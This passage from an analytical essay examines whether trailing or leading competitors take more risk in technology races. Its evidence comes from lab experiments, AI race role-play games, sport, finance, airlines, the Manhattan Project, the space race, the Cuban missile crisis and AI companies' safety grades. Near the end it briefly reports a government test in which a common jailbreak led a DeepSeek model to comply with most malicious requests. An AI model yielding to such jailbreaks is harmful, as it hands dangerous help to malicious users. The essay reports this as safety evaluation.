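| Long races | 0.84 | 1.47 | 1.65 |
| Short races | 0.96 | 1.54 | 1.76 |

Two players who were level invested about 40 percent more in total than a leader and a follower did. If speed itself is the danger, this is evidence that a tie is more dangerous.

In the model, a follower who is two or more points behind gives up at once. Many followers in the experiment kept investing, although players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. With practice, followers' average investment fell from 1.10 in the first half of the session to 0.95 in the second in groups that played the long races first, and from 0.97 to 0.59 in groups that played the short races first. Companies and governments in a real technology race don't get practice rounds, so the participants' early behavior may be the better guide to how they would act.

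Luck may also keep followers in a race. In Kassab and Xie's game, a follower can catch up only by investing more than the leader. In a 2002 experiment, David Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers' model, in which the results of research are uncertain. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and a wider gap did not turn the race into a monopoly. Tied players invested more as they neared the end, but investment generally rose with progress, so the tie may not have been the cause.

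Kassab and Xie also describe two earlier experiments relevant to ties. In one, by Aghion and colleagues (2018), fiercer competition in the product market made level players invest more and laggards invest less. In the other, by Silipo (2005), players could choose to do their research jointly. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate at first than those who started with a gap, but they stopped cooperating near the finish. Their early cooperation gives some support to Fudenberg and Koh's argument that level firms can slow down together, but it is worrying that the cooperation ended when it did, because restraint may matter most in the last stage of a race.

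### How much risk people take

Participants in those experiments could not choose how risky their research was. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, gave two contestants a choice between a safe strategy and a risky one. In their model, the best choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. If the gambles do, a leader can protect its lead by copying the laggard's gamble, like the front boat in Cabral's sailing race. Participants mostly behaved as the model predicted, which suggests that ordinary people can grasp at least the simpler strategic reasons for gambling.

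Eriksen and Kvaloy (2012) found that participants who were trailing in a tournament took significantly more risk than those in front, and that they took more risk the further behind they were. In the bell-curve example, however, a calculating laggard loses interest in gambling when its position is hopeless. The experimental result fits better with the idea that people gamble to avoid a loss, unless every laggard in the experiment was still close enough for a gamble to work.

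The gambles in these experiments harm only the gambler, and they don't represent the time a developer saves by skipping safety work. The experiments therefore support the claim that laggards seek risk, but they don't show whether laggards would neglect safety.

### An AI race with safe and unsafe moves

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the risky choice was also the faster one. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player moved forward 1 step by choosing Safe or 1.5 steps by choosing Unsafe. Unsafe also earned 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did (2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe).

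Every race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback. Players who tied faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

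Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected participants to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected participants' general appetite for risk, which they measured by asking each person to pick one of six gambles, to help predict Unsafe choices.

The data supported neither prediction. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe that often had about an even chance of losing everything.

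The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this comparison, but the table of averages is clear.) The difference may not be due to the lower risk alone, because this group played at a different time and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the group with a 60 percent maximum and 43 percent of the group with a 90 percent maximum. In the main analysis, which accounted for nationality and the course of the race, the maximum risk had no statistically significant effect.

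### What the exploratory analysis found

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at how choices changed during a race. Their main analysis used 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of a participant's next choice. If a participant had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after both players chose Safe, that chance would have been about 65 percent had the rival chosen Unsafe instead.

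Even this result depends on the statistical method. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others overall, the participant's own last move was the strongest predictor. People who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again. The effect of the rival's last move was less than half as large and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent reaction to the rival may therefore be a difference between reckless pairs and careful ones.

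The finding about falling behind is weaker still. In the fullest version of the main regression, the coefficient for being one step further ahead was −0.296 (p = 0.048). A negative number means that a participant was less likely to choose Unsafe, but this one applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Adding up the regression's coefficients gives the effect in the other cases:

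| Previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | −26% |
| Participant chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.078 | −8% |
| Participant chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +0.170 | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | +23% |

After a participant's own Unsafe move, the effect reverses, and leaders become more likely to choose Unsafe. The interaction behind this reversal (+0.466, p = 0.011) has stronger statistical support than the headline effect. Participants chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time overall, so the reversed pattern probably applies to more of the game than the pattern in the paper's title.

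The effect after mutual safety is also small. A player gains only half a step on its rival in a round, so a one-step gap takes two such rounds to open. A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 57 percent chance when one step behind and a 43 percent chance when one step ahead.

The result also changes with the choice of regression. Without a term for each participant's first move, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). Simpler regressions that estimate one effect of position for all situations give a slightly positive coefficient, so leaders appear a little more reckless, but the effect is not significant at the 0.05 level. Any correction for the number of effects tested would also raise the headline result's p-value above 0.05.

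### Why the experiment cannot show that falling behind drives recklessness

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* makes a causal claim in its title. To test that claim, the researchers would have had to give some participants a head start at random, as Kassab and Xie did, but every race started level and each player's position depended entirely on earlier choices. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their regressions show associations and don't isolate the effect of one round's choice on the next.

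The game's rules make it unusually hard to isolate the effect of falling behind. Progress did not depend on luck, so the leader was always the player who had chosen Unsafe more often. For the same reason, winners chose Unsafe more often than losers on average. Players inclined to choose Unsafe therefore tended to end up ahead, which would make leaders look reckless and could hide a real effect of falling behind. The true effect could be larger than the estimate, or there could be none.

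The rules also gave laggards a reason to choose Unsafe that was unrelated to catching up. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe and collect an extra 1.4 units per round without risk. For a player who was certain to win a ten-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, each Unsafe move also earned an extra 1.4 units but added 6 percentage points to the chance of losing about 110 units, an expected loss of about 6.6 units. Participants who understood this would have chosen Unsafe more often when behind, even if they had no fear of losing.

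At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player could even do better by staying behind on purpose. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player who did the same would tie and keep an average of only 6.8 units. A player who chose Safe once and Unsafe from then on would finish half a step behind and lose the prize, but keep an average of 16.6 units. The game protected this laggard from the consequences of its own shortcuts, which rarely happens in a real race.

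Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. It reproduces the average level of Unsafe play in the three groups, but only with a lot of random behavior. Its four strategies are always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. None of them depends on the size of the gap, so the model's fit is evidence that people may copy their rivals, but not that they take risks because they are behind.

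### What the experiment implies about ties and gaps

Even if the headline effect is real, it does not make a gap more dangerous than a tie. The regression assumes that position has a linear effect, so being a step behind increases one player's recklessness by as much as being a step ahead reduces the other's. In the example above, two level players each have a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe. With a gap of one step, the chances are 57 percent for the laggard and 43 percent for the leader, which still average 50. A gap would have to affect the laggard more than the leader to raise the total, and the regression has no term that could detect this.

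An Unsafe move in the game always gained half a step more than a Safe one, with no chance of a larger jump. The game is therefore closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model, where strong teams undercut each other's precautions, than to a model in which a laggard gambles because it needs luck.

The stakes, however, suited a test of whether laggards act recklessly. A winner who avoided a setback usually finished with well over 100 units and a loser with between 5 and 20, while a winner with a setback got nothing. Losing was therefore almost as bad as a disaster, which corresponds to an enmity of roughly 0.85 to 0.95. The players' frequent choice of Unsafe might not carry over to companies that would be content with second place.

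A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so the game is evidence about motives, not about shared disasters. Players who stayed behind could not harm even themselves, unlike the capable laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model. If setbacks had been shared, participants might have taken more care to avoid ruining a stranger, or less care because a reckless rival could ruin them anyway.

### Role-played AI races

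In a role-played race, people act as companies or governments and can try almost anything a real competitor might. The best-documented example is Intelligence Rising, a game about developing advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that it usually has four teams, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, a Wichita State University professor who co-created the game, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had not worked.

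Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games that they and other facilitators ran between 2020 and 2024. Blocs in second place that seemed likely to lose often attacked the front-runner, a pattern labelled "Bad losers" in the paper. Attacking a rival was not an option in the experiments, where participants could only invest or choose between a safe and a risky move, or in Stafford and colleagues' model, where a laggard either waits or deploys.

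Unlike a skipped safety test, an attack could start a war even if both sides' technology were perfectly safe, and a laggard could attempt one with technology too weak to win the race. A leader that widened its lead until the laggard could no longer compete might therefore remove the laggard's reason to skip safety tests but give it a reason to attack.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report no team in these games that delayed deploying a system to make it safer. This seems to count against the hope that a leader will use its lead to improve safety, but several teams often reached the end of the race together, so many front-runners may never have had a long enough lead to use. The games are better evidence that close races discourage delay than that a team with a two-year lead would refuse to slow down.

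All of this is weak evidence about how real competitors would behave. The facilitators did not run the same game with and without a gap, so they can't separate the effect of being behind from the effects of the players, the roles and earlier events in the game. They had completed forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied largely on their memories, and a dramatic attack by a losing team is easier to remember than a game in which the losing team did nothing unusual.

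The people who designed the game also wrote the analysis. A designer has to decide which actions are available, how often they succeed and how quickly AI advances, and each of these decisions can make racing or sabotage more attractive. Players may also find starting a war more fun than doing safety research, and they lose nothing when the game ends. Real officials answer to voters, generals or party leaders, and would have to live with the result.

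Role-play is still useful for finding moves that a modeller has left out. The attacks by trailing teams are a reason to add sabotage to models of races, but 43 loosely recorded games can't establish how likely it is or how large a gap would provoke it.

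## Past races in sport, industry and the Cold War

Records of some past races show where each competitor stood and how much risk it took. One way to test the argument about laggards is to check whether competitors in these records took fewer risks after they caught up. The records from sport and business cover thousands of decisions, while those from races between states cover only a handful.

### Weightlifters

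A weightlifter announces each weight before trying to lift it. A heavier weight earns a better score if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail, and a failed lift earns nothing. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) used these announcements to measure the risks that 3,763 athletes took at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. They compared each athlete's choices at different points in the same competition, so differences in talent or training can't explain the results.

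Lifters were most cautious when they were in first place. The weights they announced increased with each rank down to sixth place, where a lifter tried about 1.8 kilograms more than the same lifter would in first, half of the usual increase between attempts. Further down the ranking, the extra risk shrank, and it disappeared between eleventh and seventeenth place, depending on the method. In the bell-curve example, too, the temptation to gamble is strongest at a moderate gap. Medals also mattered, as the largest jump in risk between adjacent places, apart from the one between first and second, was between third place, which earns a medal, and fourth, which does not.

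A lifter who climbed from sixth to first therefore became more careful, as the argument predicts. But lifters took more risk while they were still closing in on a rival. Those just behind the athlete above them and well clear of the one below announced 1.2 kilograms more than lifters with near rivals on both sides. Lifters also took more risk when over half of the field was within 10 kilograms of them.

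These gambles did little harm, even to the lifters who took them. Each extra kilogram reduced the chance of success by about 1 percentage point, so the extra 1.8 kilograms reduced it by about 2 points. At any given weight, however, the same athlete was at least 10 points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero think leaders cope badly with pressure. On these figures, leaders failed more often even though they chose easier weights. The mathematical models of races leave out this possibility.

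### Fund managers

Investment funds compete in yearly rankings because the funds at the top attract most of the new money. In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) studied 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that funds losing at mid-year tended to raise the volatility of their returns in the following months more than winning funds did.

Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, made this finding less secure by pointing out that a mid-year ranking also sorts funds by how much risk they have just taken. If markets rise in the spring, for example, the riskiest funds tend to be on top in June. Their risk then drifts back to normal, so they appear to be protecting a lead. After correcting for this bias, Schwarz still found that trailing managers raised their risk.

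In daily data from 1999 to 2022, Chen and colleagues found that both leading and trailing funds reduced their volatility compared with funds in the middle, leaders by 0.42 percentage points a year and trailing funds by 0.34. The leaders' reduction grew with the size of their lead, and it was larger late in the year, when rivals had less time to respond. Trailing managers may have been afraid of losing their jobs, which would fit March and Shapira's idea that people become careful when they focus on survival.

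*The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, found that lagging hedge funds raised their risk the most, but the best performers raised theirs as well. The difference between the bottom and the top of the ranking was only 0.2 percent. *Leading-effect, risk-taking, and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* used a natural experiment to test whether trailing professional teams take extra risks and found no support for it.

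Most of the fund studies find that laggards' risk rises relative to leaders' between mid-year and the end of the year. They disagree about whether this is because laggards take more risk or because leaders take less, which matters a good deal for judging whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. If Chen and colleagues are right, the funds bunched in the middle took the most risk, and once the field had spread out, the funds at both ends took less.

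### Airlines and their profits

An airline that saves on maintenance can do more harm than a fund manager who gambles with investors' money, because people can die. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and asked whether a year of poor profits led to more accidents in the next. She controlled for flight length, international routes, flying in Alaska and the general improvement in safety over time.

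Airlines had 7.4 percent fewer accidents when their operating margin was 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline's good years with its own bad years. This makes it unlikely that bad management explains both the low profits and the accidents. The same increase in margin was associated with roughly 14 to 19 percent fewer accidents among the smallest airlines in the sample, but there was no clear effect among the largest.

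Rose could not tell why an airline's finances mattered for safety, and the possible reasons could apply even to an airline that is not in a race. An airline short of cash may be unable to pay for maintenance or new aircraft. An airline close to bankruptcy has less to lose from a crash because its creditors would bear much of the cost. A reputation for safety is also worth less to a company that may not last.

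BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Madsen found that accidents were most likely when an airline's results were close to its financial target. Accidents became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent by which an airline missed or beat the target. Rose's method could not have detected this pattern because it assumed that higher profits always push risk in the same direction. Madsen's result suggests that the dangerous company is one that can still reach its goal by spending a little less on safety, much like the runner in Stafford and colleagues' comparison who can still win by cheating.

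Neither study measured how far an airline was behind its rivals. For technology races, Rose's result implies that catching up makes a laggard safer if doing so brings in money. A company that caught up by spending all its money might be no safer than before.

### Biologists racing to publish

Scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins often race to publish first. Every result in their field is scored for quality, so researchers can measure how rushing affects it. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) studied 20,434 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. They used facts known before each project began, such as the type of protein and the organism it came from, to predict how many citations the project would attract.

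Promising projects drew more rivals. A project at the 90th percentile of predicted citations was about 4 percentage points more likely to end up in a race than one at the 10th, from a base of around 6 percent. Teams also finished the more promising project over two months sooner, and its quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that aimed to cover as many proteins as possible and cared less about being first. Quality fell with importance in these groups too, but less steeply. The difference, 0.4 standard deviations, is Hill and Stein's estimate of how much competition lowered quality.

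They also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who read that another team was almost certainly working on the same project said they would finish in 11 months, while those who read that they were probably alone said 17. The two groups' scores on an index of quality checks differed by only 3.4 percent. Scientists may be reluctant to admit they would skip checks, or they may save time in ways the index did not cover.

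The teams in these races generally don't know who is ahead, so the study compares having a likely rival with not having one. It can't show whether a visible gap would be better than a tie. It does support the mechanism in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which competitors sacrifice care for speed, with evidence from people whose careers were at stake. Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, at a cost of several billion dollars since 1971, but nobody could repair a shared disaster by redoing the work.

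### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

The American atomic bomb project began with the fear that Germany was ahead. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) includes recollections of how the Manhattan Project's leaders weighed the possibility that a bomb would ignite the air or the sea. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders, wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity at all. He later set a limit of about three in a million, the calculated risk was slightly lower, and the work continued. Polborn calls this precision a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model of the explosion.

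In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, a hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. In August 1946, a year after the Trinity test, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller completed their formal report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that this was very unlikely but recommended more work on the question.

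The fear of a German bomb was mistaken. In 1942, the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the programme stayed small. In November 1944, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who was following the Allied armies in search of German nuclear research, found papers in Strasbourg that convinced him Germany had no bomb. In his memoir *Alsos* (1947), he recalled remarking to an American officer that the United States would not have to use its own. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

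The Manhattan Project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, but hardly anyone followed him. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than in the months after Germany surrendered. He also described intense pressure to test the bomb before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam. The army carried out the test on 16 July 1945, the day before the conference opened, without warning the people who lived downwind.

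The Americans hurried more after discovering that they had never been behind in the race for the atomic bomb, so this case does not support the idea that caution follows catching up. By then they had other reasons to hurry, including the war with Japan, the coming rivalry with the Soviet Union and the two billion dollars they had spent. Careless habits also outlasted the race. In August 1945 and May 1946, when no rival was close to having a bomb, two Los Alamos physicists had fatal accidents while handling the same plutonium core.

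Germany, the actual laggard, took no great nuclear risk, but it did not know it was behind. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, hidden British microphones recorded their disbelief, because they had assumed they were ahead. A competitor's position can affect its choices only through what it believes, and both sides in this race were wrong for years about who was ahead.

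### The race to the Moon

By the start of 1967, the United States was ahead in the space race. It had flown ten two-man Gemini missions in 1965 and 1966, while the Soviet Union had not sent anyone into space since March 1965. Both countries then lost a crew within three months. On 27 January, a fire killed three American astronauts during a launch rehearsal for Apollo 1. On 24 April, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed.

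Soyuz 1 closely fits the argument that laggards take greater risks. According to Asif Siddiqi's history *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), all three attempts to fly the spacecraft without a crew had gone badly. One capsule came down with a hole burned through it and sank in the Aral Sea. Soviet managers still planned to launch two crewed ships a day apart and dock them. They cancelled the second launch only because the first ship was already in trouble. The second ship's crew of three might well have died from the same parachute fault that killed the Soyuz 1 cosmonaut.

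Apollo 1 is harder to blame on the race. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at more than normal air pressure, with flammable materials inside and a hatch that the crew could not open quickly. The board that investigated the fire found that nobody had classified the rehearsal as hazardous. President Kennedy's deadline of landing on the Moon before 1970 certainly put the agency under pressure. But NASA had also used pure oxygen in its earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft, so it had accepted this hazard when it was behind and went on accepting it when it was ahead. (A Soviet trainee, Valentin Bondarenko, had died in an oxygen-fed fire in 1961. The Soviet Union kept his death secret until the 1980s, so NASA could not learn from it.)

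In early 1961, the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race, or at best level with it. After a rocket carrying the chimpanzee Ham malfunctioned, NASA's engineers insisted on one more flight without a crew, which took place on 24 March. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth 19 days later. Alan Shepard, who might have been the first person in space, flew on 5 May, about three weeks after Gagarin. In this case, a competitor chose caution even though it was not ahead.

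Leaders took some of the boldest risks. In October 1964, with Gemini about to carry two astronauts, the Soviet Union put three cosmonauts into a capsule designed for one. They had no spacesuits and no means of escape if the launch failed. In December 1968, NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first crewed flight of the Saturn V rocket, whose previous flight had suffered several engine failures. The lunar lander was late, so NASA had only the main spacecraft to test, but American officials also feared that cosmonauts would get there first. The Soviet Union had been preparing such a flight and held back after its uncrewed test capsules kept failing.

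These decisions suggest that both sides in a race take risks when a particular "first" is within reach, rather than only the side that is behind. The United States caught up during the Gemini years, but its risk-taking did not clearly fall. Accidents had a stronger effect than whether a country was ahead or behind. After the deaths of 1967, the Americans went more than 20 months without a crewed flight and the Soviets 18. However, a crash in the space race mainly harmed the side that caused it, so the case is evidence about haste but not about how states treat a danger to everyone.

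### Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba

In 1962, the Soviet Union was far behind in intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev's boasts had hidden this until October 1961, when Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy secretary of defense, announced publicly that the United States had the stronger nuclear force. In October 1960, as the Soviets tried to catch up, a new, fully fueled intercontinental missile exploded on the launch pad while technicians were repairing it. The explosion killed dozens of people, possibly more than a hundred, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander who had pressed the technicians to continue.

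In the spring of 1962, Khrushchev decided to send shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach the United States. At home he had at most a few dozen missiles with the range to hit American cities, while the United States had well over a hundred long-range missiles. The 40 launchers he planned for Cuba could have roughly doubled his force in a few months.

In the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union resembled the dangerous laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model. Enmity was high, and the Soviet Union could not yet match the leader's best weapons, but it had older ones that would be effective if it accepted more risk in using them. Both sides were in danger. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and by some accounts its captain considered firing it.

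Historians disagree about why Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba. In his memoirs, he wrote that he mainly wanted to protect Cuba, which US-backed exiles had invaded in 1961, but he also mentioned evening up the balance of power. Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow, in the second edition of *Essence of Decision* (1999), doubt that protecting Cuba required missiles that could reach Washington, since Soviet troops and short-range weapons would have deterred an invasion. They give more weight to the American lead in missiles and to Khrushchev's hope of forcing the Western powers out of Berlin. The American missiles in Turkey, on the Soviet border, also angered him. Khrushchev may have had all these motives, but only the American lead in missiles bears on whether laggards take greater risks.

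The Soviet Union caught up with the United States in the number of intercontinental missiles around 1970. It did not attempt anything like its missile deployment in Cuba again, and in 1972 the two countries signed their first agreements to limit nuclear arms. At first sight, this is the Cold War episode that best fits the claim that catching up brings caution.

The fright of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 probably did more than nuclear parity to make the American and Soviet governments careful. They set up a direct communications link and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, when the Soviet Union was still far behind. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, partly because they considered him reckless. Both sides were also acquiring missiles that could survive a surprise attack, which reduced the pressure to use them first.

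Parity did not end the danger of accidents, either. As Stafford and colleagues note, American and Soviet warning systems repeatedly reported attacks that were not happening. Some of the best-known false alarms date from 1979, 1980 and 1983, after the Soviet Union had caught up. The same paper mentions that pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories. In the worst known case, at Sverdlovsk in 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people. The United States had abandoned its own biological weapons programme ten years earlier, but Soviet officials assumed it was continuing in secret and went on racing.

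### Do equals or unequals go to war?

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether war is less likely when two states are equally strong (parity) or when one is much stronger (preponderance). Supporters of parity think states rarely attack when they cannot count on winning. Supporters of preponderance reply that a weak state does not dare to attack a strong one, and a strong state usually gets what it wants without fighting. According to a third view, power transition theory, war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger overtakes the dominant state.

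Early statistical studies gave conflicting results. In 1972, J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey found that a more even spread of power among the major states went with less war in the nineteenth century but more in the twentieth. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler examined 20 cases of rivalry between the strongest powers. War broke out in five of the ten cases in which one rival was overtaking the other, and in none of the remaining ten. But 20 cases are very few, and some of the warring pairs fought in the same world war.

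Later researchers used much larger samples of pairs of states, and most found that equals fight more often. For example, Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), which covers 1816 to 1965, found that war was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger, though this mattered less than whether the two were neighbours, had an alliance, had advanced economies or included a democracy. In 1996, Robert Powell offered a theoretical explanation for the mixed results. In his model, war is least likely when each state's share of territory and other benefits matches its military power. A large gap in power can therefore be stable if the weaker state's share is also small, and parity can be dangerous if one state has far more than half the benefits.

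On balance, this research suggests that a large gap is safer than a tie, and power transition theory holds that the most dangerous time is when the weaker side is catching up. That conclusion does not apply directly to technological accidents. The threat of defeat or retaliation can prevent a war, because at least one government has to decide to fight, but it cannot stop a reactor from melting down or a warning system from mistaking sunlight for missiles. A weak state that would never attack a strong one may still rush a poorly understood weapon into service out of fear.

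The measurements also differ. Most of these studies estimate national power from measures such as population, steel production, energy use and army size. A state can be strong by those measures but far behind in a particular technology, as Germany was with the atomic bomb in 1942. War and accidents are connected mainly because a false alarm can start a war and the fear of war raises enmity. A gap that keeps the peace could therefore still make accidents more likely.

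### Selection and hindsight

A list of reckless laggards will make desperation look more dangerous than it is if it omits the laggards who held back. Those cases are easy to overlook because people remember races that produced explosions, fires and crises, while a trailing government that rejects a gamble leaves little record beyond minutes that few people read. The Soviet decision not to send cosmonauts around the Moon in 1968 is far less famous than Komarov's death. Nazi Germany had thousands of tons of nerve agent in 1945 and did not use it on the battlefield, even though it was losing the war.

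Choosing cases by outcome also affects the debate about parity. Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) counts 16 cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Critics answer that other reasonable lists would give a different proportion. Likewise, one could pick flights from the space race to show that leaders are reckless (the Soviet flight of 1964 and Apollo 8) or that laggards are (Soyuz 1).

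Hindsight changes how risky a decision appears. Apollo 8 looks brave and the Apollo 1 rehearsal looks negligent because only the first succeeded. The weightlifting data avoid this problem because the athletes announced their weights before anyone knew whether they would succeed. Historians have no data as free of hindsight. Investigators look for ignored warnings after an accident and find them, but nobody searches the files of a successful mission as hard. A popular story that engineers had listed 203 faults in Soyuz 1 before its launch comes largely from one man's later recollections, and some historians doubt it.

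We now know who was ahead in past races, but the competitors did not know at the time. The Americans of 1942, and those who feared a missile gap in the late 1950s, hurried because they believed they were behind, when in fact they were ahead. Classifying them by their true position would treat their haste as typical of leaders.

Even with perfect records, few races between states could settle the question, because laggards seldom catch up while everything else stays the same. Germany never caught up in the race for the bomb, nor did the Soviet Union in the race for the Moon after 1966. The United States took years to catch up in space, as did the Soviet Union in missiles, and their leaders and goals changed in that time. Weightlifters can move from sixth place to first in minutes, so they provide the clearest evidence that taking the lead brings caution, but of all these competitors, their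 mistakes do the least harm to others.

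## How leading and trailing AI companies behave

AI companies overtake each other far more often than states do, so there are more chances to see whether they become more or less cautious when their position changes. By late 2026, several companies were near the front of the race. Amodei wrote of Anthropic's "commercial lead", and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, treats OpenAI as Anthropic's main competitor. Amodei estimated that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he did so in an essay announcing a delay at Anthropic. A close race makes such a delay look like a greater sacrifice, so he had a reason to describe the race as close.

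No company has kept a clear lead for long. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its rivals took about a year to match it. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare models without seeing their names. OpenAI regained first place within weeks, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held it a year later. In July 2025, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 first, about two years after Elon Musk launched its developer, xAI. Meta and the Chinese developers have mostly trailed.

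### Safety practice by position

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, publishes an AI Safety Index about twice a year. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas, although the experts criticised its "questionable military engagements".

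The December 2025 edition allows a comparison of leading and trailing companies. The table also shows whether each company had by then published a framework for managing severe risks, and whether it had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for advanced AI.

| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 | Published framework | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
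| Anthropic | C+ | Since September 2023 | Signed |
| OpenAI | C+ | Since December 2023 | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C | Since May 2024 | Signed |
| xAI | D | Since 2025 | Signed |
| Meta | D | Since February 2025 | Refused |
| Z.ai (China) | D | None | Not signed |
| DeepSeek (China) | D | None | Not signed |
| Alibaba (China) | D− | None | Not signed |

The leading companies clearly did more. The July 2025 edition found the same division in testing before release. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial tests of whether their models could help someone carry out, say, a biological attack or a major cyberattack.

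Safety tests of AI models also suggest that trailing companies take greater risks. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. The most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The agency may be biased because the US is China's main rival, but DeepSeek publishes its models, so anyone can repeat the test.

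The grades fit the argument about laggards only roughly. xAI received a D five months after Grok 4 led an independent ranking. No company scored above a D in December 2025 on what the index calls existential safety, the area most relevant to a shared disaster. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the Summer 2026 edition again found the industry failing against existential threats. A leader's better marks for transparency or governance may do little to prevent a disaster that would hurt everyone.

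### Other explanations for the difference

Company culture may explain more of the pattern than position in the race does. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Anthropic published the industry's first detailed safety framework in September 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead. So Anthropic, which has the best grades, already had many of the same habits when it was behind.

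Lack of money can't explain Meta's low grades, since Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure in 2025. It more plausibly explains the low grades of smaller Chinese developers. They have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, and safety testing takes up chips they could use to improve their models.

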